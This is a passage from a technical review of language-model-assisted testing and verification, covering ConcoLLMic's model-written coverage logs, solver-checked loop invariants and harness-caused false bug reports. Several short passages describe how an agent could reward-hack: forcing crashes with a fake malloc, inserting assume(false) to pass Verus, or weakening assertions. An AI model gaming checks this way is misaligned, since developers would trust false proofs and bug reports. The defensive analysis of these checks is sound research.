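In ConcoLLMic, the tool whose scores differ so much between the two papers, a language model writes the logging statements that record each run. The tool then reads the log to decide whether a suggested input reached its target. The program really runs, as it does in the other tools, but the record of the run depends on code that a model wrote. Luo and colleagues compared this log with the output of GCov, a standard coverage tool for C and C++ that involves no language model. Their figures give an error rate for the check itself, which the other experiments lack.

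### How the tool records a run

ConcoLLMic sends the source code to the model in pieces of up to 800 lines. The model divides the code into *blocks* at branches and loops. It starts each block with a statement that prints the block's name and ends it with a comment. The tool uses these markers to list the source lines in each block. If a run prints a block's name, the tool counts all the lines in that block as covered.

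A script checks that every start marker has exactly one end marker and that the pairs nest like brackets. If they don't, the model gets the error message and tries again. The script can't tell whether the markers are in the right places. For example, this block would pass:

```c
fprintf(stderr, "enter bill 1");
total = price * count;
if (total > 1000)
    apply_discount();
// exit bill 1
```

The model should have given the discount line its own pair of markers. Without them, the program prints "enter bill 1" for an order with a total of 10, and the tool records `apply_discount()` as covered although it was skipped. Because the end marker is only a comment, a run that crashes halfway through a block also counts as covering all of it. The tool can also miss code that did run, because code without a marker leaves no record.

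### How the agents find an input

After each run, one agent receives the source code with the unexecuted blocks removed. It picks a branch that the run didn't take and states the conditions for taking it, in ordinary language, program code or a solver formula. A second agent looks for an input that meets those conditions.

In the paper's example, a program reads two decimal numbers and counts the 32-bit floating-point values between them. A bug appears if the count is 20 or less. With 1.00 and 1.00001, the counting loop runs 84 times, and Luo and colleagues estimate in their conference slides that the conventional path constraint has more than 1,000 clauses. The first agent instead writes that the range must contain at most 20 32-bit floating-point values. The second agent writes a short Python script that steps up from 1.0 to 1.000002384185791. With that number as the end of the range, the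 program reaches the bug.

The second agent can also query the solver Z3. According to the slides, only 1% of its actions do so, while 52% run code and 47% record its reasoning.

ConcoLLMic runs each new input and reads the log. It keeps the input if the log shows that the run reached the target lines or covered a line that no earlier run had covered.

On eight C and C++ programs, ConcoLLMic covered on average 115% to 233% more branches than four conventional symbolic tools, and 81% more than the fuzzer AFL++. But each input took 69 seconds and cost 21 cents, and SymCC produced inputs about 800 times faster on the calculator bc. Across all its test programs, ConcoLLMic found 11 previously unknown bugs, including six that none of the other tools found. Developers have confirmed or fixed nine.

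GCov measured the coverage of the C and C++ programs, so errors in the model's log can't have inflated those results. For four other programs, which mix languages such as Python and C, Luo and colleagues report coverage from ConcoLLMic's own log. They justify this by a 94% correlation between the log's line counts and GCov's on the C and C++ programs.

A correlation shows that two counts rise together, but not that they agree. A log that always reported 1.5 times as many lines as GCov would have a correlation of 100% with it. Such a constant error would cancel out of the reported growth, which ranges from 1.9 to 8.2 times the starting coverage. But the comparison doesn't measure how well the model places markers in Python, Java or Go.

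### What the comparison with GCov found

The check concerns a few particular lines, so agreement on totals is a weak test of it. Luo and colleagues therefore also compared the two tools' verdicts on each input's target lines. They used all the inputs that ConcoLLMic generated for the C and C++ programs over five repetitions, probably several thousand at about 1,500 per repetition.

| | GCov: target reached | GCov: target missed |
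|---|---|---|
| Log check accepts | 59% | 11% |
| Log check rejects | 16% | 14% |

Luo and colleagues report a *precision* of 84%, meaning that 59 of the 70 inputs the check accepted had reached their target. The *recall* is 79%, meaning that the check accepted 59 of the 75 inputs that had reached their target.

Neither figure gives the chance that the check accepts a wrong suggestion, because that chance depends only on the inputs that missed, which make up 25% of the total. The check accepted 11 of every 25 of these, so its *false acceptance rate* is 44%. For exact re-execution, this rate is zero.

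Precision looks good mainly because three quarters of the suggested inputs were correct to begin with. Accepting every input would have given a precision of 75% and the right verdict 75% of the time, slightly more often than the check's 73%. More than half of the check's rejections were wrong, since 16 of every 30 rejected inputs had reached their target.

Some of these disagreements may not be due to errors by the model. Luo and colleagues found that the model had left some branches unmarked, but they also found that GCov leaves out variable declarations and assignments, which the log counts if they are inside a block. The actual false acceptance rate may therefore be somewhat lower than 44%.

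### The same check on harder targets

The precision of a check depends on how many suggestions are right to begin with. Let p be the share of suggestions that reach their target, r the share of those that the check accepts, and f the share of misses that it accepts. Accepted hits then make up pr of all suggestions and accepted misses make up (1 − p)f, so the share of accepted suggestions that are right is

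pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

In the audit, p is 75/100, r is 59/75 and f is 11/25, which gives the reported 84%. If only 20% of the suggestions reached their target and r and f stayed the same, the result would be 0.157/(0.157 + 0.352), or about 31%.

| Suggestions that reach their target | Accepted suggestions that are right |
|---|---|
| 75% (the audit) | 84% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 5% | 9% |

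Acceptance multiplies a suggestion's odds of being right by r/f, which is only about 1.8 here. In the audit, the odds rose from 3:1 to about 5.4:1. If the check let through 1% of misses instead of 44%, it would multiply the odds by 79, and the 31% in the table would become 95%.

The calculation assumes that the error rates don't change with difficulty, which nobody has tested. Hard targets often sit in deeply nested code, where the model may be more likely to misplace a marker. But a low success rate is realistic. The weakest model in the LeetCode experiment succeeded less than 20% of the time, although it had the stricter task of following a whole path.

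### Asking again

When a suggestion fails, the obvious remedy is to request another. With an exact check, sixty suggestions are usually enough to find one that works, even if each has only a 5% chance of success.

A tool with the audit's error rates would rarely get that far. It would accept a suggestion after about two attempts on average, and that suggestion would be right only 9% of the time. If the tool tried all sixty, it would accept about 27, of which about two would be real hits.

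If no input can reach the target, every acceptance is false. With independent errors, the chance of at least one false acceptance after n attempts would be 1 − 0.56ⁿ, or about 94% after five. ConcoLLMic's errors are unlikely to be independent, because a misplaced marker stays in place throughout the search. It may cause false acceptances for almost every input aimed at one line and for none aimed at another. So the formula probably overstates how fast false acceptances spread to new targets. Rerunning the same input doesn't help, because the same marker will produce the same wrong result.

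Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this problem in model-written programs checked by unit tests. In one experiment, they used each model to generate at least 200 solutions to every task in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. They then ran the solutions that passed the standard tests on a much larger set of hidden tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing solutions that were wrong.

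Repeated sampling therefore can't raise a model's accuracy above the share of its passing solutions that are right, however many solutions it writes. For several weak models, this limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy in a single attempt, so no amount of computing would have let them catch up.

Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for errors. A correct solution earned one point, a wrong solution that passed the tests lost a set number of points, and returning no solution scored zero. Even when they assumed that computing was free, the best limit on attempts was often five or fewer. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and on hard tasks a solution that passes is more likely to be wrong. If the penalty for an error is larger than the reward for a correct solution, the best limit for a weak model can be zero.

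The same reasoning shows when ConcoLLMic's check is good enough. At the audit's success rate, accepting suggestions is worthwhile unless a false acceptance does more than 5.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good. At a success rate of 20%, the limit falls to 0.45. A false acceptance does little harm if the tool only keeps a poor starting point for later runs. It does much more harm if the tool wrongly tells a developer that a safety-critical line has a test.

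Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people in their experiments, and they leave open how the results would change if a language model wrote the tests. The false acceptance rate of ConcoLLMic's log, a related case, gives some reason for caution.

### Why inputs miss their targets

Luo and colleagues also examined 50 randomly chosen failures from oggenc, an audio encoder. In all 50, the input had not reached the branch the first agent chose.

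| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| No input could reach the target in this build | 36% |
| The program crashed on a bug before the target | 30% |
| The stated constraints were wrong or incomplete | 24% |
| The input didn't match the stated constraints | 6% |
| The run exceeded ten seconds | 4% |

The largest group includes code that the compiler leaves out unless a build option is on. The agent chooses targets from the source code, so it can pick lines that don't exist in the running program. A conventional tracer negates conditions that the compiled program evaluated during a run, so it wouldn't target code the compiler had left out.

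The crashes count as failures when the goal is coverage, but as successes when the goal is finding bugs. Four of the 11 new bugs were in oggenc, so early crashes were probably more common there than in the other programs.

Among the failures caused by the agents' reasoning about constraints, 12 involved wrong constraints and 3 involved mismatched inputs. The sample is small and comes from one program, but it suggests that the weaker step is describing the path, which re-tracing takes away from the model.

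The comparison with GCov can't detect when the second agent wrongly answers that the constraints can't be satisfied. The agent produces no input in that case, so the table of accepted and rejected inputs has no entry for the error.

### When the model also writes the environment

An input in ConcoLLMic is a Python harness that can set arguments, create files and change the environment in which the program runs. In one case, the target was a line in bc that runs only when `malloc`, the C function that allocates memory, fails. Ordinary tests almost never reach that line. The agent wrote a replacement for `malloc` that passes the first 29 calls to the real function and reports failure from the 30th call on. The harness compiled the replacement and made the operating system load it ahead of the standard version, and the run then reached the target line.

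Anyone can replay this run, but the formal argument for re-execution assumed a fixed environment, and here the model chose the environment. The run proves that bc reaches the line under some combination of input and environment. That matters only if the environment could occur in real use. This one could, because the C standard allows `malloc` to fail and a careful program has to handle that.

The same technique would also let an agent write a `malloc` that reports success but returns less memory than the program requested. A correct program could then crash. The crash would replay every time, but it wouldn't be a bug in the program, because no working allocator behaves this way.

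Forcing a crash like this would be *reward hacking*, which means meeting a measure of success without doing the intended task. *AnyPoC* (2026) presents a system that generates tests to confirm bugs reported by language models, and it lists reward hacking as its first challenge.

Luo and colleagues write that reproducing each bug through its harness ensures that there are no false positives. Reproduction confirms that the failure happens, but whether it counts as a bug is a judgment, which the developers made for nine of the 11. The published descriptions mention malformed files, unusual arguments and a damaged cookie, but not a replaced system function, so there is little reason to doubt these bugs. This judgment would be a bigger concern for a tool that produced thousands of crashes with nobody to review them.

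A tool could rely less on judgment by restricting what a harness may change. For instance, to test how bc handles running out of memory, the harness could lower the process's memory limit and keep the real `malloc`. Any allocation failure would then come from the system itself.

### How far the authors' defence goes

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that language models give wrong answers and that ConcoLLMic can't be used for program verification. For testing, they argue that a wrong rejection seldom loses a valuable input, because the tool also keeps inputs that cover new lines elsewhere. This is plausible, since taking a new branch usually runs new code. But they don't report how many wrongly rejected inputs the tool kept this way, and the tool measures new coverage with the same log. If the model left a whole region unmarked, neither rule will detect a run that reaches it.

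The second rule also can't remove a false acceptance, because it only gives inputs another way to be accepted. A false acceptance can do more harm than wasting a run, because the first agent uses the coverage record to choose its targets. If the record wrongly lists `apply_discount()` as covered, the agent has little reason to target it again. The rule that ends the search after 30 minutes without progress also uses this record. A false acceptance can therefore hide reachable code for the rest of the search, much as a false "impossible" would.

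The audit does not fully support what the paper says about deliberate attacks. The paper states that the tool discards any input that neither reaches its target nor adds coverage, which would limit the effect of misleading the model. But the check accepted 44% of the inputs that had missed their targets. The markers are also plain text that the program prints, so a hostile program might forge coverage by printing the same text.

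For C and C++, ConcoLLMic could more reliably check whether each input reached its target by rerunning it under GCov, as Luo and colleagues did for their audit. The extra run would usually take little time compared with the 69 seconds it takes to generate an input. But each language would need its own coverage tool, and ConcoLLMic's main attraction is that it works on mixed-language programs without such tools.

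### When the model gives the verdict

*Large Language Model powered Symbolic Execution* (Li, Meng and Duck, 2025) presents AutoBug, a tool that leaves the verdict on each program path to the model. The first version of the paper calls it AutoExe. The tool splits a program into paths and reduces each one to a *slice*, the code that bears on the property being checked. The model answers PASS or FAIL for each slice. The tool returns HOLDS if every slice passes, and otherwise returns the failing slice as the reason the property doesn't hold.

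AutoBug doesn't generate an input or run anything afterwards, so its errors appear unchecked in its reports. Li and colleagues used test suites and manual checks to score its answers in their experiments, but these aren't part of the tool. In a test on code from the X11 window system, AutoBug found three of five bugs.

Slicing is sensible because models do badly on long paths, and it makes each question easier. But the tool needs the model to judge many slices correctly. Suppose a property holds on all 20 slices of a program and the model judges each slice correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all 20 right only 36% of the time, and otherwise the tool will report a fault that doesn't exist. If one slice does contain a fault, a wrong PASS on that slice can produce a false HOLDS.

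After a FAIL, the tool could catch many of the false alarms by requesting an input that follows the path, running it and checking whether the property fails. No single run could confirm a HOLDS result, however. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* points out that comparing a run with its intended path needs no labelled answers, and suggests using the comparison to train models.

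*RECON* (Bappah, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of labour for Android apps. Conventional analysis finds the chains of calls that lead to a sensitive operation, and a language model interprets the conditions along the way. Bappah and colleagues say they don't aim for full soundness or completeness and intend the results for human analysts. GPT-4o interpreted 92.6% of conditions correctly. If errors were independent, it would get every condition right on only about 46% of paths with ten conditions. An analyst may still find a partly wrong explanation useful, but a tool that relied on such explanations to discard paths would lose some feasible ones.

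In *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*, Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues (2026) let a model build even more of the check than ConcoLLMic does, but they finish by running the unmodified program. Their tool looks for bugs in Python web applications. For each function, a model writes a *contract*, which states what the function may assume about its arguments and what it must deliver. The model also writes a simplified database, which CrossHair uses in place of a real one when it searches for contract violations.

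CrossHair found violations in 39.1% of 5,406 functions, or about 2,100. Most were false alarms, caused by simplified databases that allowed situations the real ones would rule out. A second agent judged each violation, and the tool then wrote a test for each one the agent considered a real bug. Running those tests on the original applications confirmed 221 bugs from CrossHair and 829 that the model had noticed while writing contracts.

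Of these 1,050 bugs, 920 also appeared in end-to-end tests, which run the application as a user would. The other 130 appeared only in narrower tests, so someone still has to judge whether the application could ever call the function the way those tests do.

The final run can't recover bugs lost in the earlier steps. As Granberry and colleagues acknowledge, a contract that is too weak triggers no warning. If the second agent wrongly attributes a real bug to the contract or the database, the tool never writes a test for it. The researchers also had the same model look for bugs by reading the code, again confirming each one with a test. This found 1,824 bugs but missed 312 of the tool's 1,050. The tool must therefore have missed nearly 1,100 of the bugs found by reading, though the totals don't show how many of those its second agent had dismissed.

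## Suggested invariants: checks by deduction

When AutoBug answers HOLDS, it makes a claim about every execution of a program, which no test run can confirm. If a loop can repeat any number of times, a verifier needs a finite argument that covers every number of passes. An inductive invariant makes such an argument possible, and a language model can suggest one.

### Three conditions for a proof

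The following loop can stop after any number of passes, because `unknown()` returns true or false unpredictably.

```c
x = 1; y = 0;
while (unknown()) {
    x = x + y;
    y = y + 1;
}
assert(x >= 1);
```

To prove the assertion, a verifier needs a condition on x and y that meets three requirements:

- *Establishment*: the condition holds when the loop starts, with x = 1 and y = 0.
- *Preservation*: if the condition holds before a pass, it also holds after that pass.
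- *Sufficiency*: if the condition holds when the loop stops, the assertion is true.

Establishment shows that the invariant holds before the first pass through the loop. Preservation extends this to one pass, then two, and so on. Each requirement concerns at most one pass, so the verifier can negate it and give the negation to an SMT solver. If the solver determines that no values satisfy the negation, the requirement is met.

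The obvious candidate is the assertion itself, x ≥ 1. It is true in every run, because x starts at 1 and the program never adds a negative number to it, but it fails preservation. The solver might return x = 1 and y = −5, which satisfy the candidate before a pass and give x = −4 afterwards. The program never reaches the first of these states, but x ≥ 1 doesn't exclude it because it doesn't constrain y.

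Adding y ≥ 0 solves the problem. If x is at least 1 and y is at least 0, then x + y is at least 1 and y + 1 is at least 0. The combined condition is inductive and proves the assertion.

This check can therefore reject a true statement, so it is incomplete. The solver's counterexample shows only that x ≥ 1 isn't inductive on its own. The statement may be false, or it may be true but need another invariant for the proof by induction.

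### Why short runs keep false candidates

Suppose a model suggests x ≤ 100 for the same loop. After n passes, x equals 1 + n(n − 1)/2, which is 92 after 14 passes and 106 after 15. A filter that ran the loop ten times would keep this false candidate.

Analysing a fixed number of passes symbolically has the same limit. As *Implementing and Evaluating Candidate-Based Invariant Generation* (2016) explains, unrolling a loop k times leaves out any behaviour that needs more than k passes. In the preservation check, by contrast, the solver can go straight to x = 92 and y = 14, which satisfy the candidate and lead to 106, without working through the passes in order.

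*Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticises an early study that scored language models' invariants by comparing them with those from Daikon, a tool that reports conditions that held in every observed run. Daikon's invariants can be false, and the comparison could also reject a correct invariant because it was written differently.

When a verifier drops one candidate from a set, it must check the others again without it, because their proofs may have relied on it. Suppose the model suggests x ≤ 100 and y ≤ 0. Both hold at the start. If the verifier assumes both before a pass, the pass preserves x ≤ 100, because adding a number that isn't positive can't increase x. Only y ≤ 0 fails, since y goes from 0 to 1. If the verifier then dropped y ≤ 0 and kept x ≤ 100 without checking it again, it would keep a false invariant. *CIll* (2026), which uses assertions written by a model in model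 checking, tests whether the whole set is inductive.

### Assuming a candidate without proving it

Verifiers usually have an `assume` statement, which makes them ignore any execution in which the stated condition is false. Suppose a tool inserts `assume(x <= 100)` at the start of each pass through the loop and again where the loop tests whether to stop, and the program ends with `assert(x != 106)`. The assertion is false because the loop can stop after 15 passes, when `x` is 106. But the assumption removes that execution, so the verifier reports that the assertion holds, which is true only of the remaining executions.

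`assume(false)` removes every execution, so any assertion after it holds. *TLA-Verus* (2026) points out that an agent rewarded for passing verification can use this statement, or hide it inside a macro. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, would still report no errors. *TLA-Verus* therefore runs a deterministic check for such shortcuts before it counts a proof as a solution.

Proofs written in good faith can also contain assumptions. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) reports a case study of a linked list in Verus whose first, hand-written version contained nine `assume` statements. These assumed that every node was still reachable after the list changed, which is much of what one would want to prove.

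### How Quokka checks a suggestion

Quokka, the tool by Wei and colleagues, asks the model for a single condition at the start of one loop. It then sends two queries to UAutomizer, a conventional verifier for C programs:

- *Validity*: does the condition always hold at that place in the original program?
- *Usefulness*: does the target assertion hold if the verifier assumes the condition?

In the paper's example, the assertion is x ≠ 700. The condition x > 0 is valid but doesn't help, since 700 is also positive. The condition that x leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 is more useful, because 700 leaves no remainder.

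Quokka reports the assertion as proved only if UAutomizer returns yes for both queries. This is sound because assuming a condition that always holds removes no executions, so a proof about the program with the assumption also applies to the original program.

A refutation needs only the usefulness query. An assumption can remove executions but cannot add any, so a violation found under the assumption also exists in the original program. This works even if the candidate is false. With the candidate x ≤ 100 and the assertion x ≠ 92, for example, the verifier would still find the violation after 14 passes. With the assertion x ≠ 106, the usefulness query would succeed and the validity query would fail, so Quokka would report an inconclusive result.

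A valid condition doesn't have to be inductive by itself. UAutomizer can find supporting facts, so it could accept x ≥ 1 in the earlier loop after proving that y is never negative. The model then only has to supply the part that is hard for UAutomizer to derive.

Quokka also rejects conditions that change a variable. In C, `x = 3` assigns 3 to `x` and counts as true, so a tool that inserted it as a condition would verify a different program.

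### Faster proofs, and a few new ones

Wei and colleagues tested nine language models on 866 C programs from SV-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. The programs average 52 lines, about two to three times as long as those in earlier tests of this kind. UAutomizer verified 342 of the conditions suggested by Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, and 710 of those from GPT-5.2, the strongest.

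The researchers also counted how many programs each tool solved that UAutomizer alone did not solve within the same time. For this comparison, Quokka took eight suggestions per program and used the one that gave the fastest proof. LEMUR and Clause2Inv are earlier tools that repair or recombine a model's suggestions, and all three used GPT-5.2:

| Time limit | Quokka | LEMUR | Clause2Inv |
|---|---|---|---|
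| 30 seconds | 41 | 15 | 20 |
| 60 seconds | 25 | 13 | 13 |
| 250 seconds | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 500 seconds | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Most of the benefit is speed. With a limit of 500 seconds, Quokka took 144 seconds per program on average and LEMUR took 283. But UAutomizer also solved nearly everything that Quokka could within that limit.

The choice of programs partly explains this. Wei and colleagues wanted to measure speed, so they concentrated on problems that UAutomizer can solve. They also ran Quokka on 47 programs that LEMUR's developers had chosen because UAutomizer could not solve them within ten minutes. Quokka solved 24 of these with a single suggestion each, and LEMUR solved 20. So a suggested invariant can speed up a proof, and on hard problems it can make one possible.

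Taking eight suggestions doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a sound verifier never proves a false condition valid. The limit is eight because, with more suggestions, the parallel queries competed for memory and processor time.

### How often models find an inductive invariant

*LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025) used a stricter test of success. The solver Z3 had to confirm all three requirements without help from a verifier that finds supporting facts. The researchers used 210 problems and took up to 50 suggestions for each.

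GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 40% of the problems with a plain prompt and 49% when the prompt explained how to construct an invariant. Replacing the explanation with similar solved problems raised this to 76%. Using both gave 78%, but that figure excludes the 53% of prompts that were too long for the model.

The gain from examples may overstate how well the model reasons. In one pair printed in the paper, the example and the new problem have the same starting values and the same loop. The example requires x = 0 once y reaches 1,024, while the new problem requires only x ≠ 1. Any invariant that proves the example also proves the new problem, so GPT-4o could have copied the example's invariant. The problems also came from a set for which researchers already knew working invariants, so the rates could be lower on other loops.

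Preservation was the hardest requirement to meet. When Akhond and colleagues prompted GPT-4o for each requirement separately, the model met establishment on 45% of problems, sufficiency on 40% and preservation on 15%.

Newer models did much better on a different benchmark. Bharti, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Loop Invariant Generation*, combined three OpenAI reasoning models with Z3 and solved all 133 problems in Code2Inv, a collection of short C programs. The model o1 needed one suggestion per problem. Code2Inv has been public since 2018, so the models may have seen its programs in training, but Z3 still checked every answer.

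### Whether feedback helps

When a checker rejects an invariant, it also gives information about why. Akhond and colleagues tested whether models can use this information by giving them two incorrect invariants for each of the 210 problems and asking for repairs. GPT-4o repaired 6% of the invariants when the prompt named the failed requirement, and 16% when the prompt also included the variable values from Z3's counterexample. Some successful repairs only removed a stray word, such as "code", from the formula.

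The results of Bharti and colleagues look more encouraging. The smaller model, o3-mini, was wrong at first on 38 of the 133 problems but corrected all 38 within three more attempts when the prompt included counterexamples or syntax errors. The experiment doesn't show how many it would have solved by trying again without this feedback.

A counterexample may be hard to use because it shows a bad state but not the mistake behind it. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) therefore check the model's reasoning. In their example, a counter j runs from 1 to m, and each pass adds 1 to a variable a or subtracts 1 from it. At the end, the program asserts that a lies between −m and m.

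GPT-4o suggested that a always lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, and that j is at least 1. These conditions hold, but they don't prove the assertion. The loop stops when j > m, and the conditions still allow m = 1, j = 5 and a = 4 at that point.

When the researchers told the model only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, it replaced the useful bound on `a` with the assertion itself. The assertion fails the preservation check, because `a` could equal `m` before an iteration and `m + 1` afterwards.

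LORIS instead prompts the model for a proof and uses a language model to translate the steps into logical formulas. One step in the proof was that j > m implies j = m + 1. A solver found this step invalid, and LORIS reported that specific error to the model, which then added the missing condition j ≤ m + 1.

The translation into formulas doesn't have to be reliable, because Frama-C, a conventional verifier for C, still checks the final invariant. If the translation is wrong, the model gets misleading feedback and may waste an attempt. Using GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 programs in the main benchmark and 47 of 50 that involve non-linear arithmetic.

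### Letting a search assemble the invariant

A model may suggest all the right conditions and still combine them badly. *LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore prompts the model for simple conditions such as x ≥ 1 or y ≥ 0. A conventional search then joins them with "and" and "or", looking for a combination that the solver accepts.

LimICE builds the invariant one proved statement at a time. In the loop with x and y, it could first prove y ≥ 0, which doesn't depend on any other statement. It could then safely assume y ≥ 0 while proving x ≥ 1, because y ≥ 0 has already been proved. The statement x ≥ 1 is *relatively inductive*, meaning that the loop preserves it as long as the earlier statements hold.

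The search uses counterexamples to discard combinations that can't work. If it runs out of candidates, LimICE calls ICE-DT, an older method that builds conditions as decision trees from the collected counterexamples and doesn't use a language model.

With DeepSeek V3.2 as the model, LimICE solved 349 of 367 problems with linear arithmetic and 47 of 50 with non-linear arithmetic. The same model solved only 195 of the linear problems when asked for complete invariants without the search. LimICE solved 322 of them with the search but without ICE-DT and two other additions, so most of the improvement came from changing the model's task.

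The fallback method matters more with a weaker model. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, LimICE still solved 326 linear problems, 39 of them through ICE-DT. The number of non-linear problems it solved fell from 47 to 32, because ICE-DT can build only linear conditions.

In one difficult case, the solution had seven statements, and by the end LimICE had collected 91 simple conditions to combine. To test the value of building an invariant in stages, Fan and colleagues gave the same model output to LimICE's search and to Clause2Inv's, which looks for the whole invariant at once. LimICE's search solved 309 linear problems and 46 non-linear ones, while Clause2Inv's solved 298 and 36.

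### Suggested invariants in ESBMC

ESBMC, a verifier for C and several other languages, uses suggested invariants to strengthen *k-induction*. This method tries to prove that a property that has held for k steps in a row also holds at the next step. The proof often fails on complicated loops without additional facts about the variables. In *ESBMC*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) describe how a language model can suggest such facts as invariants. ESBMC checks each suggestion, adds the inductive ones to the proof and returns the others to the model.

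VerIbmc builds on this approach. Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (*Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, 2026) designed it to call a language model only when methods that need less computation fail. It first runs ESBMC on the unchanged program. If the result is inconclusive, it generates simple comparisons between variables and constants, such as x ≥ 1, and keeps those that ESBMC can prove. If the result is still inconclusive, it asks the model for suggestions.

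VerIbmc can also rescue part of a bad suggestion. In one example, x counts up from 1 while it is at most 10, and each pass sets y to 10 − x before increasing x. The initial value of y is arbitrary, and the program asserts that y < 10 at the end. The model might suggest this invariant:

y = 0 and (x = 1 or x + y = 11).

The first part is false at the start, so ESBMC rejects the whole candidate. VerIbmc then tests the parts separately and keeps the one in brackets, which is inductive. When the loop stops, x is at least 11, so x + y = 11 must hold, which makes y at most 0 and proves the assertion.

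The researchers tested VerIbmc with five locally run models on 499 problems. With the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, VerIbmc solved 431. A reduced version that used the model without the generated comparisons or the rescue of partial suggestions solved 428. With Llama 3.1 8B, the full system solved 342 and the reduced version solved 307.

Wei and colleagues argue that strong models make elaborate repair and recombination unnecessary, but LimICE benefits greatly from both. In VerIbmc, the extra machinery helps a weak model solve 35 more problems and a strong one three more, so its value appears to depend on the model. Non-linear problems may be an exception, given the gap between LimICE's and Clause2Inv's searches on them.

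Pirzada and colleagues found that adding ESBMC's detailed counterexamples to the prompt often made the results worse, especially with smaller models. They suspect that the longer prompts obscured the relevant information.

### The cost of a bad suggestion

Trying a bad input usually takes one run of the program, but checking an invariant, good or bad, can occupy a solver until the time limit.

Wei and colleagues classified the suggestions from GPT-5.2 that failed:

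| Outcome | Suggestions |
|---|---|
| UAutomizer refuted the condition | 56 |
| The validity query timed out | 230 |
| The condition was valid, but the usefulness query timed out | 139 |
| Both queries timed out | 121 |

These 546 failures don't match the main results, in which GPT-5.2 left only 156 programs unsolved. The table may include suggestions that failed to speed up a proof that UAutomizer could finish anyway. Even so, only about one in ten of the failures was a refutation.

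The researchers read 50 of the timeouts and found that only seven suggestions were wrong. In 19 cases, the model had repeated the assertion, and in four more it had nearly done so, which left UAutomizer with the original problem. Nine suggestions were too simple to help, such as a basic bound on a variable. Five were strong conditions that led to hard queries, and in the remaining six cases the program's own assertion was false.

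A timeout is weak evidence against a suggested invariant, because even an easy proof can time out. In one program, c and y both start at 0 and increase by 1 on every pass through the loop, so c = y is inductive. The program's assertion involves the sixth power of y, and UAutomizer failed to prove c = y within the time limit. When the researchers raised the limit from 500 to 1,200 seconds, the number of programs solved with GPT-5.2 rose from 710 to 761.

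Some tools for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, try to reduce this work. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) removes invariants that a proof doesn't need. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a workflow that measures how much work each part of a proof requires and restructures the parts that require the most.

### What the proof still depends on

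The solver's report that no counterexample exists is the proof, and no later run checks it. If the report is wrong, a false invariant could pass. Fan and colleagues list this among the threats to their results because researchers have found such faults in SMT solvers.

The tool must also send the solver the right query. Bharti and colleagues print a template that negates all three requirements and checks the negations together. Taken literally, it would accept any candidate that meets at least one requirement. For example, x ≤ 100 fails preservation, but the negation of establishment has no solution because x starts at 1. The combined query therefore has no solution either, and the tool would accept the candidate. The paper's text describes separate checks, and in one of its examples Z3 rejects a candidate that fails only sufficiency, so the actual tool presumably works correctly. But a mistake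 this small in the checking code would remove the guarantee.

Translating the program into logic can also introduce errors. The proof that x ≥ 1 treats x and y as ordinary whole numbers. With Java's 32-bit `int`, x is 2,147,450,881 after 65,536 passes, and the next pass wraps it around to a negative number. The assertion is then false in the running program, although the proof about whole numbers is correct. A translation that modelled 32-bit arithmetic would have led the check to reject the invariant.

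Pirzada and colleagues started with 520 benchmark problems and excluded 21 because integer overflow made them fail under machine arithmetic. VerIbmc solved 431 with its best model, but it proved 14 of these only for integers of unlimited size, so those proofs may not apply to the compiled programs.

A model that can edit the file might also make the task easier by changing the program or weakening the assertion. Banerjee and colleagues guard against changes to the program's logic by comparing each version with the original. *TLA-Verus* lets a model add proof material but not delete anything from the task.

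Finally, the *specification* has to express what the user wants. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* describes a workflow in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, helps write the specification as well as the program, invariants and proof. Dafny can verify that the program meets the specification, but a person still has to judge whether the specification describes the intended algorithm.

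## Reports from practice: wrong results that passed a check

A check can leave several questions to people, including whether the specification describes the intended algorithm. Researchers and companies have described cases in which a tool's result passed its check but was still wrong. These reports show what can go wrong but not how often, because they cover only the failures that somebody noticed.

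### Real crashes caused by a faulty harness

A harness for fuzzing a software library turns random bytes into arguments and calls the library's functions in a sensible order. Writing one by hand takes expertise, so several tools now use a language model to write it. If the model gets a call wrong, the library may crash on a request that no correct program would make. The crash is repeatable, but it comes from a mistake in the harness.

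Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzAgent*, describe a harness for libaom, a library for the AV1 video format. The harness used one input byte to choose between two image layouts. In the I420 layout, each of the two colour planes is a quarter the size of the brightness plane. In I444, all three planes are the same size. But the harness always reserved memory for I420, so for an image of 100 by 100 pixels with one byte per sample, it would set aside 2,500 bytes for each colour plane, while I444 needs 10,000. When the byte selected I444, the encoder read past the end of the buffer and crashed.

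PromeFuzz, a harness generator, used a language model to diagnose a crash in libaom, and the model wrongly attributed the crash to a bug in the library. The harness had caused it by breaking a rule about image layout. The crash looked like a library bug because the invalid read happened inside libaom, six calls below the harness. PromeFuzz had given the model the crash trace and a summary of the rules for calling the encoder. The summary was accurate, and the harness followed every rule in it, but the image layout rule was missing.

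As with ConcoLLMic's replacement for `malloc`, the run proves only that the crash can happen in the setting the model built. Reporting the crash as a bug also implies that the caller followed the library's rules.

### How many of the reported bugs were false

Lyu and colleagues ran four harness generators on 20 C and C++ libraries. They then examined by hand the crashes that each tool had classified as library bugs, after removing duplicates:

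| Tool | How it filters crashes | Classified as library bugs | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFuzz | Tests each harness briefly and discards it if it fails | 89 | 5 |
| PromeFuzz | A language model reads the crash trace and a summary of the rules | 316 | 1 |
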